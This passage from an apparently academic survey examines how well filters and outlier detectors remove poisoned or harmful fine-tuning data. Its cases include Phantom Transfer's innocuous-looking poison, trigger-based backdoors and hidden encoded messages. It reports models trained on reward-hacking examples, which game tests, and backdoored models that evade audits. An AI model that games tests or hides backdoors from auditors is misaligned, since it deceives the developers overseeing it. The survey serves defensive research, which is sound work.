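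Recognising bad advice is not enough to find the influential examples. In an even mix of good and bad advice, the moderation model WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.9998, while EK-FAC scored 0.917. Yet filtering with EK-FAC reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. A language model also rated the bad advice for properties such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence, but none of these explained much of the influence.

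The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and education advice. It was not clearly higher between models from the same family. Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama helped less than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

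This fits with the success of filters that use scores from other models. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find examples that weakened Llama and Olmo, and Wu, Qi and colleagues averaged over three models to reduce the influence of any one. Such scores transfer well enough to be useful, but they may miss examples that are especially damaging to the target model. K-means and isolation forests would delete the same examples for every target model if they used embeddings from a general text encoder. Using the target model's hidden states would at least allow the deletions to differ between models.

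The table below gives one result from each experiment. The tests of harm differ, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Labelled harmful examples needed | Model | Data | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT, Choi and colleagues | Some of 100 labelled examples, to set the cut-off | Llama-2-7B | BeaverTails, 25% harmful | All data 39.9%, random removal 37.9%, filtered 28.8% |
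| DataShield, Zhang and colleagues | 100, paired with refusals | Llama3.1-8B | Alpaca | All data 61.8%, filtered 32.5% |
| DataShield, Wu, Qi and colleagues | Yes, paired with refusals | Gemma2-27B | Dolly | All data 63.2%, random removal 49.8%, filtered 18.6% |
| Gradient filter, Reddy and colleagues | 43,469 | Qwen3-1.7B | Tulu 3 | All data 47.7%, random removal 52.0%, filtered 37.0% |
| Several filters, Rosser and Lee | Descriptions or generated examples of each behaviour | OLMo 3 7B | General instructions | Better than random removal for one behaviour in seven |
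| Deletion or correction, Epifano | Yes, the bad examples themselves | Qwen2.5-14B | Medical advice and chats, 50% bad | All data 28.5%, a quarter of the bad advice deleted 26.8%, corrected 19.5% |
| EK-FAC, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* | Scored answers from a misaligned model | OLMo 3 7B | Career advice, all bad | All data and random removal about 45%, filtered about 40% |

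## When harmful examples look ordinary

Outlier filtering rests on the premise that harmful examples look unusual, but poison can consist of short, polite answers to everyday questions.

### Both detectors against innocuous-looking poison

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses innocuous-looking answers to make a model favour a chosen target. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. To measure the attack's success, Draganov and colleagues asked the model roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target.

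They embedded each pair with a general sentence encoder, all-MPNet-v2, and ran four detectors on the embeddings. Two were an isolation forest and activation clustering, whose original version uses k-means with two clusters. The other two, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, look for outliers along the main directions of variation, much as SAFT does. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining data.

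| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63.3% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 59.8% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 49.8% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 56.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 62.8% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 57.8% |

GPT-4.1 Mini never named any of the targets after training on clean data, so every filter left most of the effect in place. Activation clustering did better than random removal for all four targets, by 10 points on average. That is about twice the standard error from the small number of questions, and training runs add further variation. The isolation forest was only 3 points better than random removal on average, and 17 points worse on Stalin. Part of activation clustering's lead may also come from a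 smaller dataset, because in its original form it can discard a whole cluster, which may be far more than 10% of the data.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors find poison in mixed data, because the datasets were 100% poisoned unless stated otherwise. A fully poisoned dataset has no clean majority for the poison to differ from. A filter's recall on it equals the share of the data the filter deletes, and everything the filter keeps is still poisoned.

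Other results in *Phantom Transfer* are more informative because they compare poisoned data with clean data. A filter based on unusual word frequencies flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned examples and 3.6% of a clean dataset. A language-model judge given no information about the attack flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the clean ones. Even when Draganov and colleagues gave the judge an exact description of the attack and its target, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

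They also trained a small Gemma-3 model on labelled examples to distinguish clean data from the four kinds of poison. Its accuracy was at most 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with this classifier reduced the success rate of the Stalin attack, whose poison it recognised best, to 0%, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. Only 4,266 examples passed the filter for the UK attack, yet training on them still gave the attack a 36% success rate. A detector without labels is unlikely to do much better than this classifier, which was trained on the poison itself.

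Having another model paraphrase every answer worked about as well as this classifier and needed no labels. It lowered the average attack success rate to 32.5%, but the UK attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 36% after random removal.

It is unclear what in the text carries the preference. Earlier work on subliminal learning, summarised on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, found that a model can pick up traits, including misalignment, from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, but only if both come from the same base model. The poison in *Phantom Transfer*, however, worked across model families and often survived paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models learn to associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with the target. The poisoned answers share their subjects and format with the clean ones, so a general sentence encoder probably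 places them close together.

Some tests have mixed poisoned and clean examples, but not with these two detectors. In a smaller test with Gemma-3, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A filter that caught only some of the poisoned examples would therefore still help. Draganov and colleagues also tested a backdoor version of the attack, mixing 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones, and the backdoor survived both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing.

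### One hundred poisoned pairs among 5,040

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested anomaly detectors on a more realistic mixture of 100 poisoned pairs and 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The attack makes the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' training questions, so the harm is leaked data rather than harmful answers.

The test covered three text anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, and DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about words and sequences. SIK is a simplified isolation kernel, related to the isolation forest. After removing duplicates, the researchers ran each detector on the prompts, the responses and the complete pairs, and set it to flag the most unusual 2%. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

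| Detector | Prompts | Responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% / 0% | 38.8% / 36.9% | 14.3% / 13.6% |
| DATE | 40.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SIK | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% |

Five of the nine configurations caught no harmful examples. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give recall and precision of about 2%, so SIK's best result was no better than chance. A language-model judge that rated each pair for quality and safety did little better, with 4.1% recall and 1.7% precision.

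When given only the responses, CVDD caught far more poisoned pairs than chance would, but it would still leave about 60 in the data. In the same study, 50 poisoned pairs were enough to raise the share of training questions that Qwen2.5-14B leaked almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. The detectors also had an advantage because one of their settings matched the true share of poisoned pairs.

DATE's 40% recall on prompts is less impressive than it looks because it represents only about two poisoned prompts, given that DATE flagged about 100 with a precision of 2%. If those two were 40% of the total, only about five distinct poisoned prompts can have remained after deduplication, so the original 100 pairs must have reused a few prompts many times. A k-means filter that looks for small, tight clusters might have caught this repetition if the duplicates had stayed in the data, but the test included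 neither k-means nor an isolation forest.

### Harm inside an ordinary answer

Averaging over tokens can hide the kind of harm that An and colleagues studied, in which harmful material sits inside an otherwise benign example.

Suppose a pair made entirely of harmful tokens would lie six standard deviations from the ordinary pairs, making it an obvious outlier. A pair with only 5% harmful tokens would then shift by 0.3 standard deviations, which is less than the usual difference between two harmless pairs.

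Scoring each sentence separately would prevent this dilution but increase false positives. If every pair has 12 sentences and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a harmless pair is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%,

assuming independent errors. In the running example, it would delete about 1,100 harmless pairs. To keep the false positive rate at 5% of pairs, it could flag only about 0.4% of harmless sentences, and this stricter cut-off would miss more of the harmful ones.

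Weak signals can occur without an attacker. Google DeepMind lists seven hypotheses for why unwanted traits remained after filtering. One is that some remaining examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect, but together teach the model a more obvious version of it.

### Harmless outliers that weaken safety

Unlike the harmful examples discussed so far, which look ordinary, the harmless examples that Guan and colleagues (2025) found to weaken safety are outliers by self-influence.

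Self-influence measures how much a training step on an example changes the loss on that same example. In the earlier notation, where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, it is

⟨g(z), g(z)⟩ = ‖g(z)‖²,

the squared length of the gradient.

This partly supports removing outliers. If the most damaging of the seemingly harmless examples are outliers, some of a filter's apparent false positives degrade safety, and deleting them helps. SAFT's results fit this idea. But removing examples from a larger dataset may make little difference even if training on them alone does damage, as often happened with LARF.

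The gradient of a model's output layer shows why a gradient outlier need not be an outlier among embeddings. For a single token, its squared length is

‖p − y‖² ‖h‖²,

where h is the hidden state before the token, p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to each possible token, and y has a 1 for the token in the training data and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a prompt asks whether cooked rice can be frozen, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1. If the training response begins with "Yes", ‖p − y‖² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it begins with "No", it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is 81 times as large. The hidden state is the same in both cases because it depends only on the preceding text.

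A sentence encoder would probably place the two answers close together, since they share a subject and most of their words. It would place a lentil soup recipe far from everything else in a coding dataset, even though the model may predict the recipe easily and have a small gradient on it. Self-influence measures how poorly the model predicts an example, while a general embedding mostly captures its topic.

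This may also explain why Hsiung and colleagues found damaging examples in large clusters of list questions, since an example with many close neighbours can still have an unusually large gradient. Filtering by self-influence would not require k-means or an isolation forest, because each example gets a single score and can be ranked by it.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A set of examples can also be nearly harmless when a model trains on it alone but harmful when mixed with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning*, using poisoned data in which innocuous-looking examples share a trigger.

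In their main experiment, the unwanted behaviour was answering in German when the user's name was Michael. Qwen3-8B never did this after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task with other names or none, it answered 72.0% of prompts from Michael in German and none of the others. Longer training doesn't explain this, because the model gave no German answers after training on only the poisoned examples for as many steps. Even with twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4.0%.

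They then kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when none of the data was poisoned, 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and 0% when all of it was poisoned.

The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour, though it is smaller. Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test for a task instead of doing the task properly, together with a system prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.3% of the time before training, 6.7% after training on these examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a dataset in which they made up 20% of the data. Under an ordinary system prompt, the model trained on the mixed dataset gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a test without the reward hacking prompt would have missed the change.

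Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and it mostly credits the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

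L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Predicted strength |
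|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.40 |

The last row represents a filter that removes 80% of the poison and none of the clean data, but cuts the predicted strength by only about half. The formula reproduces the shape of the results, but Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. The formula doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the behaviour from poison alone once there were about 50,000 poisoned examples.

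In practice, the similarity between the clean and poisoned data also affected the rate of misaligned answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, replacing the clean examples with Alpaca reduced the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with school mathematics reduced it to 6.0%. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean data with Alpaca reduced the rate to 0%.

A moderation classifier that scores one example at a time cannot detect harm that arises only from a combination of examples. Outlier detectors compare each example with the others, but only by distance or ease of separation, which doesn't reveal what the model will learn from them together. A developer who tests the flagged examples by training a small model on them alone could find no harm and put them back in the dataset.

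On the other hand, the poisoned examples must differ from the clean data in some way to have an effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings. An embedding that represented the name clearly might therefore separate the two groups. But thousands of prompts from people called Michael, from one company, or from one template are not suspicious in themselves.

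The lack of a trigger probably explains why clean data weakened the attack in *Phantom Transfer*'s experiment on mixtures. The clean examples taught the model to behave normally on the same kinds of prompt as the poisoned ones. With a trigger, the model can learn one behaviour for prompts that contain it and another for the rest. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models on data they had constructed, and it is unknown how often ordinary fine-tuning data meets these conditions.

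### What no filter can tell from the data

There is a simple limit on how well any filter can separate two kinds of example. Let P be the distribution of harmless examples and Q the distribution of harmful ones. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of examples. The examples that a filter would delete are one such set, so its recall R and false positive rate F satisfy

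R − F ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the distance in the running example is 0.1 and the false positive rate is 5%, recall is at most 15%. The filter then removes at most 30 of the 200 harmful pairs, and it also removes 490 harmless ones. No detector or cut-off can improve on this. A better embedding can help only if the current one has lost information, because converting text to vectors can reduce the distance but never increase it.

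*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about how the data is distributed, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. In the customer-service dataset, every prompt with an odd phrase gets a recommendation for the same kettle. The phrase might be an attacker's trigger or the name of a shop that sells only that kettle. The training pairs could be identical in both cases, so an algorithm given only the pairs cannot distinguish them.

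Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about how harmful examples are distributed, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Draganov and colleagues note that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) showed that attackers can beat data sanitization, the removal of suspicious data before training, on simple classification tasks.

### Crude poison, provenance and audits

Many attacks are much less subtle, and filters often stop them. The same defences that failed in *Phantom Transfer* worked well on older kinds of poison. On a backdoor dataset with a fixed trigger word, the word-frequency filter and the judge both removed all the poison. The word-frequency filter removed no clean examples, while the judge removed 6% of them. For poison that gave a model a Hitler persona, the informed versions of both filters, which were built with knowledge of the attack, had a recall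 of 100% and almost no false positives. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught all the poison, but the word-frequency filter caught none.

Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide information in the choice between innocuous answers. For each attack, they mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones and gave a GPT-5 judge the full codebook. The judge removed every encoded example and kept every ordinary one. An outlier detector would have to find the pattern without the codebook.

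Clustering filters such as RFTC have also stopped backdoors that repeated the same inserted text. Filtering therefore forces attackers to avoid repeated phrases and obvious triggers, even if it cannot stop attackers who do.

Provenance, the record of where each example came from, can make a weak filter much more useful. Suppose the 10,000 pairs come from 50 contributors with 200 pairs each, and one contributor supplied all 200 harmful pairs. A filter with a recall of 15% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 30 of that contributor's pairs and about 10 from each of the others. If the flags are independent, the count for an ordinary contributor has a standard deviation of about 3, so 30 is far outside the normal range. The user could inspect or remove everything from that contributor, including the roughly 170 harmful pairs the filter missed. But a contributor who writes only in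 Finnish would also have a high count, and an attacker could spread the harmful pairs over many accounts.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between whole datasets. If poison shifts one coordinate of the embedding by a tenth of a standard deviation, a filter that judges single examples by that coordinate can achieve a recall at most 4 percentage points above its false positive rate. But the average over 5,000 examples has a standard error of 0.014 standard deviations, so the shift is seven times as large as the error. The comparison requires a clean dataset of the same kind, which is hard to obtain. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) reports an unsupervised method that identifies the hidden trait in *Phantom Transfer*'s data, for which matching clean data exist. A developer who knew the trait would know what to test for, even if the responsible examples remained hard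 to find.

When the data sources are known, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify each source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. They have not tested this, and it would not help if the trigger were part of the user's request.

Audits of the fine-tuned model can catch some of what data filters miss. For the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, Draganov and colleagues asked each model directly about its loyalties and favourite things and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned one. Petri, which uses one language model to interrogate another, gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores.

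Backdoored models were much harder to catch, because the questions did not contain the trigger. Direct questions raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations of Gemma-3, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2. The rate for the clean control was 10%. The judge never identified a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues recommend audits that use the model's internals, such as by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning, as CANARY does.
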